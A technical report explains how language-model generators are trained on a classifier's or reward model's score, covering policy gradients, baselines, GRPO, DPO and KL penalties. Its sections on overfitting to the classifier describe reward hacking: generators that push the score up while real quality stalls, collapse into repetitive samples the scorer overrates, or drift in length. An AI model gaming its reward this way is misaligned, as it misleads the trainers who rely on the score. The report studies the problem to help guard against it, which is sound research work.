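# Training text generators on a classifier's score, and how they overfit to the classifier

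## What it means to train on a classifier's score

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities set by the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training that shifts those probabilities towards some purpose. One way to fine-tune a language model, here called the generator, is to score its texts with a second model, called a classifier, and train the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely. The score might measure how positive or toxic a text is, or how likely people are to prefer it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants. In all such training, the score is only a proxy for what the trainer wants, so the generator can learn to raise the score without writing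 any better.

This report is about using a classifier as a reward, where its score changes the generator's weights. Classifiers can also filter a training set before a generator learns from it, or steer decoding, the choice of tokens while a trained generator writes.

### The loop

A small public example is Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a software tutorial in which GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learns to write favourable film reviews. The copy of GPT-2 had already made one training pass over reviews from the film site IMDB. The classifier is a version of BERT, a text-reading network from Google, and it learned to separate positive from negative on labelled reviews from the same site. Training repeats four steps:

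1. The generator writes. GPT-2 receives the first two to seven tokens of a real review and continues it for another four to fifteen.
2. The classifier scores. BERT reads the opening and the continuation together and returns a number for "positive", higher when the text looks more favourable. "This movie was really bad!!" gets −2.73 and "this movie was really good!!" gets 2.56.
3. The score becomes a reward, the number that training tries to raise. Here the reward is BERT's positive score, less a charge for drifting away from the original GPT-2 (the KL penalty).
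4. The generator's weights change. A policy-gradient method makes continuations that earned more than expected more probable, and the others less so.

Each round handles 256 reviews, and about eighty rounds take two hours on a single graphics processor. BERT's weights never change. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a log of the same kind of run, contrasts this training with supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer. Here the generator gets one number for a whole text, with no indication of which words led to it or what a better review would look like. In the log, scores are spread broadly around the middle for the first ten rounds and later cluster at the high end.

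Hugging Face compared the two versions of GPT-2 on sixteen openings. The mean score rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The sample is tiny, but the larger limitation is that the scores come from the same BERT classifier that supplied the reward. The results show that the loop raised the score, but not whether a reader would find the new reviews more favourable, or even readable.

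### Why score instead of imitate

The obvious alternative is to collect good texts and train the generator to reproduce them. That would work well for film reviews, since IMDB has thousands of labelled positive ones, so the tutorial's film-review task serves only to demonstrate the method. The case for scoring is stronger where good examples are scarce. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) addresses tasks that have too little supervised data and whose goals a hand-written reward formula would capture poorly.

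*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an online essay about applying Ziegler and colleagues' code to folk tunes and poems, argues that a generator trained to imitate a corpus copies the bad along with the good and ends up near the average. Trial and error could do better, but it needs ratings for millions of samples, more than any person has the patience to give. A model trained to predict people's ratings can supply as many as needed. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on writing style, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a scorer that then rated two million continuations. The essay's own results were poor. After some 7,400 ratings, the tuned generator won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The author suspected that there were too few ratings, and found that bad samples got high scores rather easily.

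Judging text usually seems to be easier than writing it, and researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Without this gap, being able to score text with little compute would be of little use. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition. *G* is the average quality of a single text from a model, and *V* is the average quality of the text that the same model picks as best from *N* of its own attempts. The gap exists if *V* − *G* is above zero for some *N*. In the paper's experiment, two sizes of the open model Qwen3 wrote short stories, and each compared its own stories in pairs and chose a winner. The chosen story beat a single unselected one more than half the time from *N* = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with *N* and was larger for the larger model. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged quality, so the experiment measures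 agreement with a stronger judge rather than with readers.

One reason for the gap, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), is that a verdict is often a choice between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while writing requires a long series of choices that each add to the difficulty. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also treats verification as typically the easier task, but discusses a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles (the checks that decide whether a program behaves correctly) than at telling correct oracles from faulty ones.

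Training a scorer first, then training the generator on its scores, tends to work better in practice than training the generator directly on the data people supplied. This is odd even where judging is easier than writing, because the scorer learns from the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the extra step can only lose information, and proves that both methods produce the same generator if scorer and generator can represent equivalent sets of functions and training finds the exact optimum. The paper also tests several explanations for the difference on a summarisation task. The one with the least evidence against it is that the rule for separating good summaries from bad is simpler than the rule for writing one, so it can be learned from less data. On this explanation, reinforcement learning then has to search only among generators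 that are optimal for some simple scorer, a much smaller set than all generators.

Direct comparisons between training on scores and imitating example outputs have had mixed results. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a generator trained on the scores of a 20-billion-parameter verifier reached 84.20 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while one that imitated the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model reached 81.93. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports the opposite on a benchmark about diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Imitating 1,200 correct answers brought a model to 0.785 on the hard portion, while fifteen steps of reward training moved the untuned model only from 0.311 to 0.314. That was a short run, and a program did the scoring instead of a trained classifier, but the result fits how reward training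 works. It can only increase the frequency of outputs the generator already sometimes writes, while a demonstration can show the generator something it would never have produced. If every attempt at a prompt fails in the same way, the scores are equal and the generator learns nothing from them.

### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in what they were trained to distinguish and in whether their weights stay frozen while the generator trains. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

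| Scorer | What it tells apart | While the generator trains |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | Positive texts from negative ones | Frozen |
| Detector | Texts with one property, such as toxicity, deception or invented facts, from texts without it | Usually frozen |
| Reward model | Texts that people preferred from texts they passed over | Frozen, or retrained at intervals |
| Discriminator | The generator's texts from reference texts, often human-written | Usually updated throughout |
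| Language model as judge | Whatever the instructions in its prompt describe | Usually frozen |

A reward model differs from a sentiment classifier in that its training data are comparisons and not labels. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard form, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. The reward model assigns each text *y* a score *r*(*y*), and the probability that a person prefers text 1 to text 2 is

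P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every text's score would not change the predictions, and a reward-model score of 3 means nothing by itself. Lambert also describes two related models that learn from labels of right and wrong. Outcome reward models estimate whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and process reward models grade each step of the reasoning.

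Whether the scorer is frozen or retrained matters because the generator's texts change during training, and a reward model trained only on the original generator's output soon has to score texts unlike any it has seen. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two arrangements on summarisation. In one they trained the reward model once, and in the other they retrained it nineteen more times as they collected human choices on the generator's latest summaries. Both arrangements used 60,000 labels, and human labellers preferred the summaries from the retrained one for 64 and 65 percent of articles on the two datasets. Retraining made no difference on simpler style tasks. It also made the software harder to build and debug, and bad labels harder to catch in time. As a compromise, they recommended that later work alternate between training the generator against a frozen scorer and gathering a batch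 of new judgements.

The word "critic" can refer to two different things in the film-review experiment. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* uses it in the everyday sense, for the model that judges the generator's output, which here is BERT. In actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, the critic, also called the value function, is a network that predicts, partway through a text, how much reward is still to come. Hugging Face's code includes one as a small extra output attached to GPT-2. It learns from the rewards that arrive during training, and its predictions set what counts as "more than expected" in the fourth step of the loop. It doesn't judge the text independently, so if BERT's scores are wrong, it learns to predict the wrong scores.

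### Target quality and overfitting to the classifier

Target quality is what the trainer wants and the score stands in for. For the film reviews, it might be that a reader would take the text for a sensible and favourable opinion of a film. BERT's positive score is a proxy for this, meaning that it correlates with target quality in the texts on which someone checked it. The two correlate well among IMDB reviews, but they may not for a string of superlatives that mentions no film. No IMDB reviewer would have posted such a text, but a generator rewarded for a high score might well produce one.

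A generator overfits to the classifier when its score keeps rising while target quality stalls or falls. Many researchers call this over-optimisation and count it as a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. Motwani and colleagues, for example, used a language model as judge to reward a story-writing generator according to a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the generator's win rate in comparisons with the untrained model's stories fluctuated and showed no consistent improvement. A score can also be a weak proxy from the start. When Ziegler and colleagues trained one generator on a review-sentiment classifier and another on human choices, labellers preferred text from the one trained on human choices in 77 percent of cases.

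Lambert, in the same textbook's chapter on over-optimisation, distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting. A model that has overfitted in the ordinary sense has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones, and the measure, such as accuracy, is appropriate for both. A generator that has overfitted to a classifier can score well on new examples too. If GPT-2 has learned that superlatives raise BERT's score, it can use them to score highly on openings it has never seen. Testing on new prompts, the usual check for overfitting, therefore does not reveal the problem. The trainer needs human readers or a held-out classifier, which measures the same property but was not used in training, to judge the text.

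The distinction is less clear-cut in practice, because the classifier also learned from a finite set of examples and may have overfitted to them in the ordinary sense. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a collection of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two to train a generator. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other model's. Both models had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so the extra gains probably came from quirks of the model used for training. A held-out classifier can expose such quirks, but not a fault that both models share, such as a bias towards long and confident answers in the human choices they learned from.

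Lambert describes a pattern in which quality first rises with the classifier's score, then peaks and declines while the score keeps climbing. A generator that stops training at the peak has gained from the classifier, but the score alone does not show where the peak is. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the wording of Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too blunt a description of training runs because it leaves out the early stretch in which the measure still works.

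## How a score becomes a change in the generator's weights

Training a neural network moves each weight in the direction that improves some quantity. The gradient gives that direction: it is the rate at which the quantity changes when the weight changes slightly. Training a generator on a classifier's score therefore requires the gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights. The chain rule usually provides this by multiplying the rates of change along every link from weight to result, but here one of the links is missing.

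### Why the classifier's gradient cannot flow back

The generator's token probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, and the classifier's score varies smoothly with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens. Between the two, the generator draws a token at random. Suppose "good" and "bad" each have probability 0.50, and the software picks "good" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.50. If a small change in the weights raises this threshold to 0.51, the same random number picks the same token as before unless it lies between 0.50 and 0.51, in which case the token switches from "bad" to "good". The text's rate of change with respect to the weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the switch, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient. Image generators avoid this problem because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly,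 whereas a token can only be replaced by a different token. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that sampling is the only step that blocks gradients. Inside the network, the attention layers connect each position to the earlier ones by paths that gradients can follow.

One repair is to replace the drawn token with a blend of tokens during training. *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* (2024) gives the formula for a common version, the Gumbel-softmax:

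v_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Here π_i is the probability of token *i*, g_i is random noise, and the temperature τ sets how sharp the result is. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, and at a high one the result is a mixture. A "straight-through" variant passes a real token to the classifier but computes the gradient as if it had passed the mixture. According to *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026), feeding in the plain probabilities gives a steady gradient but optimises mixtures that the generator can't output once it has to choose real tokens, while the Gumbel versions stay closer to real sampling but are noisier. A classifier that learned from real sentences also can't be relied on to give a sensible score to a mixture of 60 percent "good" and 40 percent "bad".

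### The policy gradient

Most training of language models on scores takes a different route, one that never needs the classifier's gradient. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the generator continues prompt *x* with text *y*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward. The quantity to raise is the expected reward,

J = Σ_y π(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*).

Changing the generator's weights doesn't change the reward of any given text. It only changes how often the generator writes that text, so the gradient acts on π alone:

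∇J = Σ_y *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇π(*y*|*x*).

This sum runs over every possible text, which is far too many to compute. But ∇log π equals ∇π/π, so π∇log π can stand in for ∇π:

∇J = Σ_y π(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*)].

The last expression is an average over texts that the generator writes. The trainer can estimate it by sampling texts, scoring them and computing ∇log π for each. This gradient is easy to compute because the tokens are fixed once sampled, and their probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. This estimator is called REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.

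*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this gradient with the one for imitation, ∇log π(*y**|*x*), where *y** is a reference text from a dataset. The policy gradient contains the same term, but it replaces the reference with the generator's own text and multiplies the term by the reward. In effect, the generator imitates its own texts in proportion to their scores. A text with a reward of zero contributes nothing, and a text with a negative reward becomes less likely.

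The policy gradient uses only the classifier's score, so anything that returns a number can serve as the classifier. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small generator on another model's guess about whether that other model had written the generator's answer. In one set of runs the judge was GPT-5 Mini, whose weights and output probabilities are not public, so no gradient could have passed through it. The software sent it the same yes-or-no question ten times per answer and turned the *m* yeses into a reward of log((*m* + 1)/12). Because the policy gradient ignores the classifier's internals, which might show which words to change, it needs many samples to find those changes by trial and error.

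### An example with three completions

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions. The generator assigns each one a logit, which can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the expected reward J with respect to logit *i* is π_i(*r*_i − J), where π_i is the probability of completion *i* and *r*_i is its reward.

| Completion | Probability | Score | Score minus expected reward | Gradient on the logit |
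|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.14 | +0.042 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.44 | +0.088 |

The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46. Completion A scores below this and loses probability, while B and C score above it and gain. Adding the gradient of the expected reward to the logits once would change the probabilities to about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 and raise the expected reward to about 0.487.

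Each gradient is also proportional to the completion's current probability. If the generator wrote C once in ten thousand attempts, C's score of 0.9 would hardly affect the update, and most training runs would never sample it.

### What a baseline does

The table uses exact probabilities for every completion. A real trainer has only a few samples, and the gradient estimate from one sample can point the wrong way. If the generator writes A, the REINFORCE estimate is A's score times ∇log π, or 0.2 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) = (+0.10, −0.06, −0.04), which raises the probability of the worst completion. Because all three scores are positive, each update raises the probability of whichever completion the generator wrote, and only averaging over many samples gives the correct direction.

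The remedy is to subtract a baseline *b* from the reward. With *b* = 0.46, drawing A gives −0.26 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) = (−0.13, +0.078, +0.052), which already lowers A and raises the others. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because the term it adds has an average of zero:

E[*b* ∇log π] = *b* Σ_y π ∇log π = *b* Σ_y ∇π = *b* ∇(Σ_y π) = *b* ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to one, so their total cannot change. The argument requires that *b* does not depend on the text it is applied to. In the example, the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.224 without the baseline and 0.029 with it, so the trainer would need nearly eight times as many samples without the baseline to get an equally precise update.

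Baselines matter even more for reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score would not change the average update, but it would make the update from a small batch much noisier. Subtracting a baseline removes the ten. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this problem by rescaling their reward model so that its scores on the original generator's texts had mean 0 and variance 1.

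The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. In actor-critic methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, the baseline comes from a value network, the critic, which predicts future reward. Another option is to sample several texts for one prompt and compare each text's reward with the average reward of the others. This takes less compute because there is no second network to train. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) uses this leave-one-out baseline.

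### GRPO and groups with nearly equal scores

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares texts within a group. For each prompt the generator writes *G* texts, often eight or sixteen, and text *i* gets the advantage

A_i = (*R*_i − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The mean includes the text's own reward, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the text. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this is harmless. Subtracting the group mean gives exactly (*G* − 1)/*G* times the leave-one-out advantage, and the learning rate absorbs a constant factor.

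Dividing by σ has a larger effect, because it gives small differences in score the same weight as large ones. A group of four texts with scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 has advantages of −0.93, −0.93, +0.42 and +1.44. A group with scores 0.702, 0.702, 0.706 and 0.709 has the same advantages, because the differences and σ are both a hundred times smaller. If the classifier's scores carry random error of a few thousandths, the differences in the second group are noise, but the generator is trained on them as strongly as on the real differences in the first.

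The effect is most extreme in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two texts per prompt, dividing by σ removes all information except which text scored higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, considers eight texts, seven of which tie while one scores higher by the smallest possible step. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if it had succeeded completely and they had failed completely. Software usually adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this reduces the effect only when the score differences are about as small as the constant. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving a lower limit on the noise in each prompt's update and showing that this limit rises as the variance of the prompt's rewards shrinks.

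Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this division harms real training in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model's scores, with and without the division. Removing it raised the generator's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on the creative-writing prompts of another test, ArenaHard, though the uncertainty ranges on ArenaHard overlap slightly. GPT-4o judged both tests, so the gains don't merely reflect the reward model's scores. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marked answers right or wrong without error. This fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise, since error-free marks contain none.

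When a program marks each output right or wrong, the rewards in a group often tie, and the generator learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. If the generator succeeds with probability *q*, a group of *G* outputs ties with probability *q*^G + (1 − *q*)^G, which is 66 percent for *q* = 0.05 and *G* = 8. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would tie on Big-Math, a collection of over 200,000 problems. A classifier's fine-grained scores almost never tie. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, at most 1.1 percent of groups of four had equal classifier rewards, against 74 to 93 percent with a program's verdicts. Some of the small differences were informative. In groups where all four generated programs were wrong but passed different shares of their tests, the one that passed more got the higher reward in 62 percent of pairs. This is better than chance,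 but in the other 38 percent the update favoured the worse program.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division by the group's standard deviation to avoid a related bias, which gives more weight to prompts that the generator nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so that a group whose rewards differ only slightly has only a slight influence.

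### One score for many tokens

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(*y*|*x*) is a sum with one term per token. The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of every term by the same advantage. If a review reads "A wonderful film and and and" and BERT rates it highly, training makes both "wonderful" and each repeated "and" more likely. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens contributed to the reward.

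Averaging over many samples partly solves the problem. The word "and" appears in both low-scoring and high-scoring reviews, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel, while "wonderful" appears mostly in high-scoring reviews and becomes more likely. But the number of samples needed grows with the length of the text. Averaging also distinguishes tokens only by their correlation with the score, so it reinforces an empty superlative as much as good writing if both raise the score equally.

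The scorer's output usually arrives as one reward at the end of the text, according to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025). A value network can divide this reward among the tokens by predicting the final reward after each one. A token gets a positive advantage if it raises the prediction and a negative one if it lowers it. SeqGAN, an early text generator trained against a discriminator, instead completed each partial text several times and averaged the scores. GRPO uses neither method and gives every token in a text the same advantage.

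GRPO in its original form averages over each text's tokens, dividing the text's contribution by its length. A bad text with an advantage of −1 puts −0.02 on each token if it has 50 tokens, but only −0.002 if it has 500. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this favours short answers among the good ones and long answers among the bad ones, and reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that the same bias partly explains why DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoning model wrote longer answers as it was trained, a change many had attributed to deeper reasoning. The paper also found division by length in several popular implementations of PPO.

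Dr. GRPO removes the division by each text's length, and DAPO gives every token in a batch equal weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both as too rigid and learns the weighting during training. All these changes affect how much weight long texts get, but none identifies which words in a text were responsible for the score.

### Turning a probability into a reward

A classifier usually computes a logit and converts it into a probability *p* that the text has the desired property. The trainer can use *p* as the reward or transform it first, and four choices are common.

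| Reward | Bounds | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Between 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| log *p* | At most 0, no lower bound | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | None | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| −log(1 − *p*) | At least 0, no upper bound | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

The rewards *p*, log *p*, −log(1 − *p*) and log-odds all rank texts in the same order, but they space them differently. With *p*, a move from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the reward, so a generator whose texts all score near 0 gets little contrast to learn from. With log *p*, the same move adds 2.3, while a move from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost nothing, so training concentrates on getting rid of the worst texts. The reward −log(1 − *p*) is nearly flat for bad texts, but near *p* = 1 it rises by 2.3 each time 1 − *p* falls to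 a tenth of its value. Log-odds rise steeply at both ends.

A reward that grows without bound as *p* approaches 1 seems to risk overfitting. A rise in the classifier's score from 0.99 to 0.999 may reflect better writing, but few classifiers have been tested to see whether such differences are meaningful, and training will push the generator toward them whenever they increase the reward. Ziegler and colleagues nonetheless used the log-odds of their sentiment classifier directly, with a KL penalty to limit overfitting. Reward models are similar, because the difference between two of their scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one text to the other.

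GRPO weakens the protection that a bound on the reward provides. In a group of two texts with *p* = 0.990 and *p* = 0.999, the scores differ by only 0.009, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages −1 and +1, whichever of the four rewards the trainer chose. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards affect the advantages, and log *p* is then sensitive to outliers. For example, if four texts have *p* = 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.000001, using *p* as the reward gives the first three advantages of 0.85, 0.57 and 0.28. Using log *p* gives them 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, because the one very low score inflates the standard deviation and almost erases the differences among the others. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* clips *p* at 0.000001 before taking the logarithm, which stops the reward from falling below −13.8 but is too low a limit to prevent this effect.

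The same paper compared four forms of reward in a pilot on school mathematics and programming. The figures are percentage-point gains in accuracy over the untrained model.

| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *p* | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Log-odds | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| *p* | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Yes-or-no verdict (*p* above ½) | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Log *p* came first on both tasks. However, each figure comes from a single short training run, and the means have standard errors of about two points, not counting variation between runs. The other three ranked in a different order on each task, so the pilot supports log *p* for this set-up but provides little evidence about the others. It did not test −log(1 − *p*).

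### Selecting, pairing and editing texts

A score can also change the weights without a policy gradient. The simplest alternative is best-of-*n* selection followed by imitation. The generator writes *n* texts for each prompt, the classifier scores them, and ordinary supervised training on the highest-scoring text makes the generator more likely to reproduce it. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) covers this method under the name rejection sampling. Repeating the cycle with the improved generator is often called expert iteration.

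In the three-completion example with *n* = 4, the classifier picks C whenever C is among the four samples, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. It picks B with probability 0.35 and A, which must fill all four places, with probability 0.06. A generator that matched these probabilities exactly would have an expected reward of 0.75, up from 0.46. Only the order of the scores matters, so *p* and log *p* give the same picks. The method also wastes information, because it never trains on the losing texts.

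Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues (2023), does use the losers. It learns from pairs, each with a preferred text *y*_w and a rejected text *y*_l. The pairs usually record human choices, but a classifier can supply them by scoring two texts and labelling the higher one as preferred. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − log(π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*))]),

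where σ is now the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is a constant. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. At the start the generator equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Making the preferred text relatively more likely than the rejected one lowers it. Only the gap counts, so the preferred text can even become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further.

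Li and colleagues compared GRPO with DivPO, a version of DPO that prefers the most distinctive of the high-scoring texts and rejects the least distinctive text. GRPO scored 48.7 percent on AlpacaEval and DivPO scored 43.5. DivPO kept more variety, with 4.3 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 2.1 for GRPO and 5.3 for the untrained model. Because DivPO chose its pairs partly for variety, we can't tell from this comparison how much of either difference comes from DPO itself.

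Gwern Branwen proposed a third alternative in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* after disappointing results with PPO. His runs took days, and each tended to collapse into a single repetitive sample that the reward model wrongly scored highly. He argued that it makes little sense to build a scorer whose gradients are available and then treat it as a black box. In his proposal, the trainer turns a text into embeddings, holds the reward model's weights fixed and uses gradient ascent to adjust the embeddings so that the score rises. The generator's weights change only if the trainer then trains it to imitate the improved texts, a step Branwen treated as optional.

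The best-scoring embeddings that gradient ascent finds may lie between tokens and correspond to no sensible text, as Branwen acknowledged. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses a reward model's gradients to suggest tokens while a generator writes, found that the gradients for individual tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning. Gradient ascent is also an efficient way to find texts that the scorer overrates. Branwen counted this partly as an advantage, because running it from many starting points at once would expose many faults in the reward model, whereas a PPO run exposed one. People could then rate those texts and retrain the reward model on them. Gradient ascent looks much less attractive as a way to improve a generator against a scorer that stays frozen.

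### Whether the generator learns from its own outputs

Training is on-policy when the generator learns from texts written by its current version, and off-policy when the texts come from an older version, another model or a person. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are on-policy, but in practice they often update the weights several times on one batch, so the later updates use slightly outdated texts. PPO's clipping limits the resulting error.

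On-policy training lets the generator explore. If it produces a new kind of text, the classifier scores that text in the same round, and a high score makes similar text more common in the next. The generator can therefore find writing better than anything in a dataset, but it can also find phrases that the classifier wrongly scores highly. Best-of-*n* selection explores in the same way, but only as often as the trainer draws fresh samples. With a single round, the generator can't build on what it finds.

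Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. The generator may drift towards new kinds of text during training, but the classifier never scores them, so a trick that appears in none of the pairs earns no reward. A trick that does appear in them can still spread if the classifier preferred the texts that used it. The generator also gets no correction when it drifts towards bad text. Some trainers avoid this by sampling and labelling new pairs during training, which brings back exploration and its risks. In gradient ascent, the search through the scorer explores, and the generator only copies what the search finds.

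GRPO and DPO therefore differ in more than their update formulas, which matters for experiments that trained generators against lie detectors with both methods.

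## Loss terms that keep the generator stable

A generator trained only to maximise expected reward should end up always writing the highest-scoring text. In the example with three completions, C scores 0.9, and any probability left on A or B lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect scorer. Even if C were the best reply, few people would want a language model that could write only one reply to each prompt. Real training runs usually stop short of full collapse, but the texts become repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues list reports of this from translation, summarisation, story generation and programming.

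### The KL penalty

The usual remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of itself from before training. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the modified reward

R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)),

where β sets the price. A text that the generator has made ten times likelier than it was under the reference model costs 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the generator's own texts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. To estimate it, the software runs the reference model over each text the generator has just written and subtracts one log-probability from the other.

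KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A generator that wrote only the best 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's texts, in their original proportions, would have a KL of about 10 nats, because ln 22,000 is about 10.

The penalised objective has an exact optimum. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J = E_π[*r*] − β E_π[log(π/π_ref)] = −β E_π[log(π/(π_ref e^(*r*/β)))].

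Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), and define a new distribution

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* gives J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and traces the result to older work that treats control as statistical inference. For the three completions, the optimum depends on β as follows.

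| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.61 |

The DPO loss is derived from the same formula. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The β log Z term is the same for every text that answers a given prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected text's reward from the preferred text's.

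In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at several values of KL by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by e^(*r*/β). After two million training continuations, their generator's reward was still clearly below these estimates, and longer training closed most of the gap.

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they fixed a target KL and let β vary. The software raised β by up to 2 percent per update if the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it by up to 2 percent if it was below. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, on continuations of 24 tokens. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes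 little compared with stopping once KL reaches a threshold.

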